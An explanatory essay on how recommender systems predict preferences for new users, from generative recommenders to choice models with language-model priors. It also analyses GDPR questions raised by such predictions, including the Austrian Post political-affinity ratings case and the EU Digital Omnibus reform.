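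Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot LLM-Based Recommendations on Cold-Start Users*, include other customers' data in the language model's prompt. Their sample prompt lists five products in one shopper's order of preference, then asks for recommendations for a 29-year-old interested in e-readers, home automation and streaming accessories. The prompt thus supplies another customer's history for this one prediction, in addition to any such histories a model might have learned from earlier.

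### Generating the next item

A generative recommender needs a way to name items. Product numbers are arbitrary, so many developers use semantic IDs, short codes that similar items partly share. De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) describe building such codes for podcasts and audiobooks at Spotify in *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning*. They turned each item's description into a vector and found the nearest of 256 numbered reference points. That point's number became the first part of the code. They then subtracted the point from the vector and repeated the step on the remainder, with a new set of 256 points each time, until they had four numbers. This gives about 4.3 billion possible codes for a catalogue of just over 10 million items. Two podcasts on similar subjects will often share the first number or two.

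The developers then train a language model on many people's sequences of codes to predict what comes next. To make a recommendation, the model writes a code one number at a time, and the software blocks any number that would not lead to a real item. Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use semantic IDs as inputs to more conventional ranking models, where they improve cold-start performance, according to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026).

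Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*, tested eight generative recommenders and two older ones on toys, short videos and computer games. They kept 10% of the users out of training, then showed the models between one and ten of each user's past items. The models had ten attempts to predict the user's next item from the whole catalogue.

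OneRec, the best model for these new users, made successful recommendations to 6.0% of them on toys, 6.3% on videos and 6.1% on games. Its success rates for users whose histories it had trained on were 8.0%, 8.4% and 8.3%, so new users with a handful of past items got about a quarter fewer hits. For SASRec, the stronger of the older models, the drop was 30% to 39%.

New items were a much harder problem. OneRec found them less than 1% of the time, and models that named items by their titles found them 1% to 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to how a model writes an item's code. After the first number, few continuations are possible, and the model tends to follow those it saw in training. A new person whose few items are familiar does not cause this difficulty, because the model has seen many other people choose those items. Larger language models narrowed the gaps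 only slightly, and further training by reinforcement learning did not help consistently.

Spotify's researchers went further and removed the listening history. With histories, their model put the right podcast episode in its top ten 57% more often than Spotify's existing system. Without them, it did so 48% less often. Each figure compares the two systems on the same group of listeners, so the figures do not show how much worse newcomers fare than other listeners. The existing system had an advantage with newcomers because it uses features designed for them, including weak signals such as which shows a person follows or previews. The new model still received the newcomer's country of registration and preferred languages.

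Tencent's news assistant relies more heavily on information about the person. Su, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation*, trained it partly on reasoning that GPT-4 wrote, which included inferring a person's likely interests from their demographic details. When a newcomer asks for news, the model generates the first three numbers of a code, and the software looks for current articles that match. For people with no reading history, the first number was right 18.0% of the time. There are 32 possible first numbers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

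The assistant scored only 11.9% on its tasks for people with histories. Those tasks were different, and newcomers' articles may have clustered in a few popular categories that are easier to guess, so the result doesn't show that histories reduce accuracy. The profile also contains more than 25 features covering demographics, preferences and behaviour patterns, so the platform can know a person quite well without a list of the articles they clicked.

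### Starting from other people's tastes

A choice model makes the role of other people's data easier to see. It describes each item by a list of attributes, *x*, and each person by a list of tastes, *β*, which says how much each attribute matters to them. Multiplying the two lists together, as in matrix factorisation, gives the item's appeal, *β* · *x*. People don't always choose the most appealing item, so the model adds a random error to each appeal. With a standard assumption about the errors, the chance that the person chooses item *j* is

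P(*j*) = exp(*β* · *x_j*) ÷ Σ exp(*β* · *x_k*)

where the sum runs over all the items on offer, and exp means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the given power.

A newcomer's *β* is unknown, so the model starts with a distribution of tastes, called a prior, which is usually estimated from earlier users' choices. The prior is often a bell curve with average *μ* and spread *Σ*. The model's prediction for a newcomer is the average of P(*j*) over all possible tastes, weighted by how common each taste is.

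In the earlier dieting example, video A is about dieting and lasts four minutes, and video B is about travel and lasts nine. Suppose each minute of length lowers a video's appeal by 0.1 points for everyone. Two groups replace the bell curve here to keep the arithmetic short. Interested people add 1.5 points for dieting, and everyone else subtracts 1.5.

- For an interested person, A has an appeal of 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 and B has −0.9. The chance of choosing A is exp(1.1) ÷ (exp(1.1) + exp(−0.9)), or 88%.
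- For anyone else, A has an appeal of −1.5 − 0.4 = −1.9 and B still has −0.9, so the chance of choosing A is 27%.

Suppose interested users choose A 88% of the time and other users choose it 27% of the time. If 8% of all earlier users were interested, the model estimates a newcomer's chance of choosing A as 0.08 × 88% + 0.92 × 27%, or about 32%. If it uses the newcomer's region, phone type and time of day to place them in the segment where 30% were interested, the estimate rises to about 45%.

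Once the newcomer chooses, the model updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

new belief about *β* ∝ chance of the observed choice given *β* × old belief about *β*

If the newcomer from the segment picks A, the probability that they are interested rises from 30% to 0.264 ÷ 0.453, or 58%. Before that first choice, the model's estimate of the newcomer's tastes comes entirely from the prior.

A new service has no earlier users whose data could help predict a newcomer's preferences. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model instead. In one example, the model reads about a woman aged 39 to 54 who earns 50,000 to 100,000 Swiss francs a year, commutes in second class, has no luggage and pays her own fare. It then estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. An answer of 30 means that each extra minute counts against a journey as much as an extra half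 franc on the fare. The paper converts such answers into average preference weights, *β*, and puts a fixed spread around them. It also tests the language model's own uncertainty estimates, but these had to be widened about sixteenfold before the method learned well from real choices.

They tested the method on seven sets of choices, mostly from surveys, with 100 test users in each. The table shows how often each starting point predicted a choice correctly before the model had seen any of that person's choices. A "profile" here means the personal details in the dataset.

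| Choices | No prior knowledge | Language model, no profile | Language model, profile | Earlier users, no profile | Earlier users, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
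| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

The language model was clearly better than nothing, but data on earlier users were better still. Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model's prior. On a measure that penalises overconfident predictions, it would take roughly 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. On plain accuracy, it would take about six at most, except for beer, where it would take about 65. So a few dozen willing respondents, rather than millions of histories, may be enough for a company to make a fair first guess in choices like these.

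The accuracy partly reflects how alike people are. Most travellers prefer faster and cheaper journeys, so a model can predict many of their choices without knowing anything specific to each traveller. Videos and songs have no obvious equivalent of a lower price, so first guesses about them are probably worse. The benefit of a good prior can also be brief. In predicting choices of London trips, electric cars and beer, a model that started with no prior knowledge matched the accuracy of the language model's prior after one observed choice.

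### What the newcomer still has to provide

In this research, "no history" usually means that the person has not yet interacted with the items on offer. The predictors may still use a good deal of information about the person.

| Predictor | Input data about the newcomer |
|---|---|
| Ranking films from a profile | age, gender, occupation |
| Ranking jobs from a profile | degree, graduation year, management experience, often work history |
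| Ranking in the "broad" setting | one or a few past items |
| Generative recommenders in Zhang and colleagues' tests | 1 to 10 past items |
| Spotify's model without listening history | country of registration, languages |
| Tencent's news assistant | a profile with more than 25 features |
| Choice model with a profile | varies: age and gender, often income, and for cars also marital status, daily mileage and attitudes |
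| Choice model without a profile | none |

When a service holds any of these details about an identifiable user, they are personal data under the GDPR, and data minimisation and purpose limitation apply to them. A user's written description of their own interests is personal data just as a log of their clicks is. Some of the details are arguably more intrusive than the history they replace, since many people would rather tell a company which ten films they have seen than give it their income, marital status and employment record.

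When the choice models had data on earlier users, adding the newcomer's profile changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points on five of the seven datasets. On those results, a company would struggle to show that it needs someone's income and education. The profile raised accuracy by seven to eight points on the London trips and beer datasets. The London profile included car ownership and whether the person had a driving licence, which are plainly relevant to whether someone will drive. With the language model's prior, adding the profile lowered accuracy on four datasets.

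The choice models without a profile come closest to using no personal data about the newcomer. One version still needs data on earlier users' choices. The other needs only a description of the task and a language model, though whether the language model itself contains personal data is a separate question. Popularity ranking needs equally little data about the newcomer. Among the generative recommenders, Spotify's model comes closest because it uses only a country and some languages, but as a result its recommendations were much worse than the existing system's.

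With no profile, a choice model makes the same first prediction for every newcomer who faces the same options. This protects newcomers, because the company has not sorted them into groups or inferred anything particular to them. The protection may last for only one choice. In the dieting example, picking video A raises a newcomer's score from the 8% average to 22%, and the company now has a piece of behaviour and a score specific to that person.

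## Austrian Post's predictions of party preference

Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post (Austrian Post), made predictions about real people similar to the invented dieting score in the earlier example. It is licensed to sell addresses for direct marketing, and it supplies advertisers with the details of people likely to want what they offer. From 2017 it also estimated how receptive people were to advertising from each political party. It had no record of how they had voted, so it relied on what other people had told pollsters.

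### How the company rated people

The most detailed account of Austrian Post's method comes from *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court. Polling institutes ran anonymous surveys for Austrian Post, asking people about their age, education, income and place of residence, and whether they were interested in election advertising from the parties. The company then used these traits to form marketing groups. For each group, it used the polls and regional election results to calculate how likely a member was to be interested in advertising from each of five parties. The court also mentions religious affiliation among the traits in this calculation.

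In the last step, the company placed named people in the groups and gave each person their group's rating for each party, which was "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". It stored the ratings with the person's name, address and date of birth, and sold the data to political parties, among others. It did not ask these people for consent.

The logic is the same as for the dieting segment. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the women polled in one group wanted leaflets from party A, compared with 8% of all Austrians. The company could reasonably rate every woman in the group "high", including thousands whom no pollster had interviewed, yet seven in ten women in the group would not want the leaflets. The court did not record where the company drew the line between "low" and "high".

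The court also did not record how many people received ratings. It found that the company gathered information on the party affinities of "the whole Austrian population", nearly nine million people. The phrase probably describes the population the company was making estimates for, since its files can hardly have covered every child.

The practice became public when the press reported that the company was selling information about individuals' political leanings. Austria's data protection authority opened an inquiry on 8 January 2019. On 11 February it ordered the company to stop processing the ratings immediately and to delete them within two weeks, unless a legal exception applied.

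### The argument that the ratings described groups

Austrian Post replied that the ratings were not personal data. It argued that a rating described an anonymous marketing group, and that placing someone in that group produced at most a conjecture about them. It compared the ratings to published election results, which are not considered personal data even though anyone who knows how a district voted can estimate how a resident probably voted.

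The lawyer Rainer Knyrim made a version of this argument in an Austrian law journal in 2019, describing the ratings as abstract averages that the company merely "ascribed" to people, and a civil court of first instance agreed with him. In a dispute from 2019 published by the legal database JUSLINE, the company also relied on a provision of Austrian trade law and, in case the ratings were personal data after all, on its legitimate interests.

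The higher courts rejected the main argument. In November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the data protection authority, applied much the same three tests that the EDPB uses to decide whether information relates to a person. It found that a rating was a statement about a particular person, estimated from statistics and not at random. The rating's purpose was to avoid wasting advertising on people who would ignore it. It could also affect the person by determining whether they received a party's advertising.

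Austria's Supreme Court, the highest court for civil cases, reached the same result in April 2021 in a lawsuit by one of the people rated. It reasoned that a record marking an individual as a member of a group is personal data, while a collective statement about the group is not if nobody can draw conclusions from it about any individual.

In December 2021, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof quoted this reasoning with approval and used it to answer the argument about election results. Austrian Post had assigned its figures to people it identified by name, which an election analysis does not do. The court added that an estimate can be personal data even if it is wrong, just as "X is a reliable employee" is information about X even if X is unreliable. It considered the answer so obvious that it saw no need to consult the EU's highest court.

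None of the higher courts denied that the ratings came from averages. The company was right that a "high" rating was weak evidence of what any one woman in the group thought, but it sold the rating as information about her, and parties could use it to decide whether to write to her. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not rule on the poll data and group probabilities behind the ratings.

### Whether a guess can reveal a political opinion

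Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing some kinds of personal data, including data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Austrian Post's ratings were therefore far harder to defend if Article 9 covered them.

Austrian Post argued that derived data cannot reveal an opinion. It had not asked the people it rated about their politics or observed their behaviour, so in its view there was no opinion for the data to reveal. It also warned that the opposite view would extend the special categories much further than the EU's legislators intended.

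The Supreme Court interpreted Article 9 as covering presumed political preferences, because the article protects people from discrimination and someone can suffer discrimination for opinions that others only suppose they hold. Austrian Post had put the claimant in the target group for advertising from the FPÖ, a right-wing populist party. The court thought that this rating, considered with his other ratings, plainly showed the opinion the company attributed to him.

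The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and went slightly further. It held that indirect hints are enough if an average, objective observer could recognise the opinion from them. Low ratings also count, because rejecting a party or being indifferent to all of them is a political attitude. The court did not accept the company's claim that this was harmless marketing, since the company had sold the data to parties campaigning for votes. The Federal Administrative Court had already rejected the trade-law defence, and the company did not pursue it.

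The EU's highest court has taken a similarly broad view of sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a publicly funded organisation had to declare his private interests, and the authorities would publish the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and the court held that publishing data that allows this deduction counts as processing special-category data.

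In *ND v DR* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, the same court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer is buying them for their own use.

These rulings support the Austrian courts but don't settle the matter, because they dealt with facts about the person concerned, namely a partner's name and an order for medicine. Austrian Post predicted people's party preferences mostly from strangers' answers. When its case reached the EU court, the question was only about compensation.

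The company's warning about overreach is also somewhat persuasive. A video app that scores how likely a user is to watch a party leader's speech makes a prediction similar to "receptive to advertising from party A". On the Austrian reasoning, if the score clearly suggests a political leaning and the app attaches it to an identified user, the app may need that user's explicit consent. A score for a single speech is arguably much vaguer than ratings for five parties side by side, since people also watch politicians they dislike. The Supreme Court accepted that Article 9 does not cover data that support only vague conclusions about someone's politics, but no court in this case had to decide how vague those conclusions must be.

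The Supreme Court also left open whether Article 9 covers the step before the rating, when a company takes harmless facts, such as a person's address and sex, to guess their politics. If it does, the ban would apply to a new user's region and phone type as soon as an app used them for that purpose. If Article 9 covers only the finished score, a company could still collect such facts under the ordinary rules.

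### Seven years of dispute over the fine

In October 2019 the data protection authority fined Austrian Post 18 million euros. According to Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data*, the fine also covered the reuse of data on how often people received parcels and moved house.

On 26 November 2020, the Federal Administrative Court upheld the ban on processing the ratings without consent but cancelled the fine. Under Austrian law as the court then understood it, the authority could fine a company only if it first showed which person in the company was responsible for the breach, and it had not done so. The court did not cancel the fine on the basis of the company's argument about groups.

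In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a German case, that authorities may fine a company without attributing the breach to an identified person, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Austrian fine was then revived. 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the violations and set the fine at 16 million euros.

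In this second decision, purpose limitation worked much as its drafters must have intended. Austrian Post was using people's own histories. It had used records from its parcel business for marketing, and mail-forwarding orders to predict who would move house. The court found that customers had not provided the parcel data for anything like this, so the new use was incompatible with the original purpose.

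The courts stopped Austrian Post's party ratings because they revealed people's political opinions without consent. Data minimisation played no visible part in the decisions and, as with the dieting segment, could have removed only a few coarse facts. If Austrian Post had used the same method to predict interest in gardening catalogues, Article 9 would not have applied, and the company could have argued that its legitimate interests allowed the predictions.

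The case returned to the highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, in 2026. The court's summary *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026) concerns how much blame the company deserved. Austrian Post had asked its data-protection manager and data-protection officer to check the ratings. They wrongly concluded that the ratings were not personal data, so the company never considered whether they were specially protected. The court still found gross negligence, but held that the attempt to check should count in the company's favour when setting the fine. A fines database entry with the same date as the ruling, *13 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Ö Aktiengesellschaft* (Holzhofer, 2026), lists the amount as 13 million euros.

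### Compensation for an unwanted prediction

The man whom Austrian Post had linked to the FPÖ asked for 1,000 euros in compensation, which would go to him, whereas a fine goes to the state. He is identified as UI in the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). He had not consented to the rating and felt insulted by it. Austrian Post had not passed it to anyone else, but he said that knowing the company kept it had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure.

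The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the ratings about him, but the lower courts refused him compensation. They held that a breach of the GDPR did not automatically entitle someone to money, and that his feelings were not serious enough to qualify under Austrian law. The Supreme Court asked the EU court whether this was right.

On 4 May 2023 the EU court ruled that a claimant under Article 82 of the GDPR must show a breach, some damage and a causal link between them. But national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, and non-material damage such as distress can qualify. National law determines the amount, as long as its rules do not make compensation impossible or excessively difficult to claim in practice.

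This gives limited protection to someone who objects to a prediction. The claimant does not have to prove the prediction false, which would be awkward because "high" can be a fair description of a group without fitting the person. But the claimant does have to prove that the breach caused some harm, and mild annoyance may bring very little compensation even if a court accepts it as damage. UI could be upset only because he had found out about the prediction, and the sum he asked for would not normally cover the cost of a case that goes through three levels of court and a reference to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

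### A rating for a street, or for a moment

The ratings counted as personal data because the company had linked them to named people. Linking them to device or account identifiers would have had the same effect. A company might therefore try to avoid the rules by linking predictions to groups of people instead of individuals, or by not storing them.

Suppose Austrian Post had stored only a figure for each street, such as a 30% chance of interest in party A, and had delivered the party's leaflets to every home in the streets with high figures. For a street with several hundred residents, the figure is much more like an election result than like UI's rating. Under the Supreme Court's distinction, it would probably fall outside the GDPR, although the court said that this depends on the size of the group and how detailed the statistic is. If a street has only one house, for example, its figure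 is a rating of the family who live there.

The exemption would also be easy to lose. The Supreme Court's example of marking an individual was a company that sorts the residents of a street into a spending class for advertising. Austrian Post knew who lived at each address, so it could have turned a street rating into personal ratings with a single lookup. As long as it did not, there would have been no file of personal political labels that could leak or be sold. Everyone in the street would still have received leaflets because of what their neighbours were like.

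Discarding the rating changes the legal position much less. The GDPR's definition of processing includes using and erasing data, and does not require storage. If Austrian Post had calculated UI's rating, used it to decide whether to send him a leaflet and deleted it a second later, it would still have processed data about his presumed political opinion. Deleting the data later does not undo a breach either. In a case that reached the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2024), the Federal Administrative Court held that a person could still obtain a ruling that the company had violated their rights, even though it had since deleted the data.

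Under the Federal Administrative Court's test, Article 9 would cover a rating that exists for only a second, even if the rating poses little danger because no employer or official will ever see it. The court asked whether data of this kind can cause the harm that led the Austrian courts to apply Article 9, and regarded the particular processing steps as irrelevant.

In practice, however, the people concerned would have had trouble proving anything if Austrian Post had discarded each rating after use. In 2019 one woman used her GDPR right to ask the company what data it held about her. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2024), it replied that it used personal data and "statistical extrapolations", which it offered to business customers for marketing. If it had kept no ratings, it would have had none to disclose, and journalists would have had no product to report on.

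Recommender systems can work this way. They score thousands of items for a user in a fraction of a second, show the few that score highest and need not keep the other scores. A user who opens the app and sees a party's video at the top cannot tell whether the app predicted their politics or the video was popular that day.

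## Whether a trained model or a statistic still counts as personal data

The Austrian courts did not rule on the group probabilities behind Austrian Post's scores, and recommender systems depend on similar information. The dieting example used a single percentage, based on 600 interested users out of 2,000, while a large system uses a trained model that can consist of billions of numbers learned from other people's behaviour. Data minimisation and purpose limitation apply to such a statistic or model only if it is personal data.

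### When data leave the GDPR

Under Recital 26, whether data is anonymous depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The CJEU treats a means as unlikely to be used when the real risk of identification is insignificant, because the law forbids identification or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The Commission summarised this case law in a draft recital, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

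A percentage that is safe when rounded can fail this test when it is exact. Suppose one user in the dieting segment deletes her account, and the app recalculates the share interested in dieting. The share falls from 30% to 29.965% if she was interested and rises to 30.015% if she was not. Someone who has both figures to three decimal places, and knows that she alone left in between, can work out whether she was interested, though an outsider will rarely know all this.

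Once a figure is anonymous, the company can keep it forever, sell it or reuse it for advertising. A user can make the app delete her viewing record, but not the 30% figure. That is fair to her, since the rounded figure reveals nothing about her. The newcomer is worse off, because the app uses the figure to judge them, while its anonymity depends on whether anyone could trace it back to the earlier users.

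### When a trained model is anonymous

In December 2024 the EDPB (2024) applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 and rejected the idea that training always makes personal data anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, must be "insignificant". National authorities have to judge this case by case, and the company has to supply the evidence. The IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that the company must show, for example, that attacks designed to reconstruct training data do not work.

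The answer differs between the recommenders described earlier. A nearest-neighbour system needs other people's ratings for every prediction, so it cannot be anonymous while those ratings belong to identifiable accounts. In matrix factorisation, each user's list of tastes is personal data about that user. After training, the company could delete these lists and keep only the numbers that describe items. Those numbers are probably anonymous for a film with thousands of ratings, but not always for an obscure one. If the average rating is 3.5 stars and a film's only rating is five, the model may store a value of up to +1.5 for that film. Anyone who knows who rated it can work out that person's opinion from the value. Developers usually shrink such values towards zero, which obscures the exact rating but may not hide that it was high.

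It is harder to show that language models are anonymous, because their training text names real people and a model can sometimes reproduce information about them. Both of the likelihoods the EDPB considers concern the people in the training data. A model that guessed other people's politics very accurately, but revealed nothing about anyone in its training data, would therefore count as anonymous.

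Training on personal data needs a legal basis even if the finished model is anonymous. Companies often rely on legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the company has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB's view is that companies cannot treat this as the default basis for training. Minimisation matters when judging necessity, although Bufi and colleagues' results from cutting training data suggest that many recommender companies could justify keeping a lot.

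### What unlawful training means for later use

The EDPB also considered models trained unlawfully on personal data. If such a model still contains personal data and the company that trained it keeps using it, the original breach may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the facts. If another company takes over such a model, it must make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

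If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model. A company that uses the model on new people must still follow the GDPR when it processes their data, but the unlawful training does not make that processing unlawful. An authority can still punish the unlawful training, and the EDPB's list of possible measures runs from fines to an order to delete the dataset or even the model.

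Suppose the video app had collected its 10,000 viewing records illegally, calculated its segment percentages and then deleted the records. The earlier users could complain about the collection. The newcomer could complain about the app's use of their region and phone type, but could not object that the app had used illegally collected data to learn what those details predict. Some reformers want purpose limits to apply to models themselves, partly to close this gap.

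### Statistics and decisions about one person

A company that wants to reuse old records for training might also rely on the allowance for statistical purposes in Article 5(1)(b). Under Recital 162, however, the result of such processing must be aggregate data, and neither the result nor the underlying personal data may be "used in support of measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person".

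The share of 600 in 2,000 is aggregate data, so it meets the first condition. It also meets the second if the app uses it to decide how many dieting videos to commission. But if the app uses it to put a dieting video at the top of one newcomer's feed, the statistic supports a decision about a particular person, on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A company could reply that the condition exists to stop a statistics office from using census answers against the household that gave them, so "particular natural person" should mean someone in the data, which excludes the newcomer. The wording doesn't favour this reading, because the drafters wrote "any particular natural person" although they used the narrower term "data subject" in the same recital. The company could also argue that the order of a feed is too trivial to be a "decision", but Recital 162 doesn't require serious effects, whereas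 Article 22 expressly does.

No article of the GDPR defines statistical purposes, so a court would probably turn to Recital 162 for a definition. The company's best reply is that recitals do not bind anyone in the way articles do. The recital also allows companies to use statistical results for other purposes. A recommender that applies a segment's statistics to individuals therefore probably falls outside the allowance, but a popularity list that is the same for everybody probably falls within it.

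Losing the allowance may matter little to a video app, because the allowance applies only to reuse. An app that told its users from the start that it would learn from their viewing to recommend videos to everyone does not need it. A company with records from another line of business, such as Austrian Post with its parcel data, would have to pass the ordinary compatibility test. The factors in that test include the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the company collected the data and the likely consequences for the people concerned.

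The condition also gives the newcomer little basis for a complaint. The forbidden reuse would be a breach in how the earlier users' records were handled. Article 77 gives people a right to complain to an authority about the processing of data relating to themselves, and those records do not relate to the newcomer.

### The same data in different hands

In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 4 September 2025), the CJEU held that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, let shareholders and creditors comment before it decided whether to compensate them. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not match the codes to names. Such data are pseudonymised, meaning that the names have been removed but someone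 can still match the data to them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. A lower EU court annulled that finding, and the CJEU then held that the lower court had erred, according to eucrim's *Case C-413/23 P*. A separate regulation covers EU institutions, but its definition of personal data matches the GDPR's.

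Three of the CJEU's conclusions in *EDPS v SRB* matter for recommenders. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that content, purpose or effect can each be enough to make information relate to a person. Pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may have no realistic way of identifying anyone. Jones Day's *CJEU clarifies scope of personal data in EDPS v SRB decision* (2025) notes that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data. The SRB could identify the people who commented, so it had to tell them that Deloitte was a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

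Suppose the video app replaces its users' names with codes and sends the 10,000 viewing records to an outside firm, which trains a model for its own business. The app still holds personal data and must tell its users about the firm. If the firm has no realistic way of finding out who the users are, the records are not personal data for the firm. It could then keep them indefinitely and train other models on them.

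Removing names may not be enough to stop the data from being personal. In Biega and colleagues' data, one or two known films were enough, on average, to single out a profile, and a company that can match a few films to public reviews may be able to link the whole profile to a named person.

The ruling changes little for the app that serves the newcomer. The app can identify the user, so it still holds the 30% score as personal data. But the app might buy its predictions from a supplier, sending only a region, a phone type and an hour and getting back "30%". The supplier probably cannot identify the newcomer, so the request and the answer might not be personal data for the supplier. If it supplies predictions as an independent business, the duties fall on the app, which may know very little about how the supplier reached its answer.

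### The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would add a version of this idea to Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal. The IAPP reported that the EU's data-protection regulators objected that this would let the Commission decide how far the law reaches.

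*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the new definition as a codification of *EDPS v SRB*. But in a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the definition as inconsistent with the court's rulings and a significant narrowing of the law. They have a point about later recipients. In a 2023 case on vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU held that when a carmaker gives the numbers to someone who can link them to an owner, they become personal data for that recipient and indirectly for the carmaker. Under the Commission's wording, the carmaker could argue that the numbers had not become personal data for itself.

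Another part of the proposal would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. It would also allow leftover sensitive data, such as political opinions, in AI training sets. The Commission proposed a separate law on the AI Act at the same time, and that law is already in force.

### The Council's answer

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the governments' October position leaves Article 4(1) unchanged but puts part of the Commission's idea in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person. If the third party passed the data to someone who can, that would again count as processing personal data. A firm that works on another company's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would have to explain what good pseudonymisation and anonymisation look like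 in practice.

For the outside firm training on coded viewing records, this version is close to *EDPS v SRB*, and it spells out the position on later recipients. It is narrower than the Commission's version because, if the firm sold the records to a data broker able to identify people, it could not claim that it had never handled personal data.

The Council kept the Commission's article on AI, now numbered 88bis. It would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or running an AI system. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A developer could hardly use this exception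 for incidental data to collect people's known political party preferences and train a model to predict other people's.

Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's known objections concerned trade secrets and cookie rules more than the definition of personal data.

The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. In July, Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the work, said the package should leave the definition of personal data alone (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). Members presented a first draft report that month, and noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament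 to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026).

### The arguments over the reform

Business groups mainly argue that a broad definition of personal data wastes effort. CIPL, a privacy think tank, asks lawmakers in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) to write the relative test into Article 4(1), arguing that too broad a reading diverts limited compliance resources from the risks that matter to individuals. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, calls the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) objected to an earlier Council draft because it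 left more of the interpretation to regulators, whose strict readings had in his view made reform necessary.

CIPL's argument is persuasive for a company like Deloitte, which received comments labelled only with codes and had no key, but less so for companies that hold long behavioural records. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) points out that organisations can often re-identify people in pseudonymised datasets by combining them with other data. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon warns that the Commission's definition would make large categories of advertising data formally non-personal, leaving hostile states and scammers free to exploit them further down the chain of data brokers.

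Much of the remaining dispute concerns AI training. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, accuses the Council of a "digital expropriation". It argues that any processing a company did in the context of AI would automatically become lawful, even if the data were decades old or concerned people who were never its customers. In noyb's view, the promised safeguards add nothing because they would apply anyway.

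"Automatically" probably goes too far. Cornelißen notes that companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, since legitimate interest requires it. But the new article would make it much harder to dispute that AI development is a legitimate interest, leaving only necessity and the weighing of rights open to argument. On safeguards, noyb is right about processing that relies on legitimate interest, where people can already object. The Council's text would also let people object to AI processing on other grounds, such as a contract.

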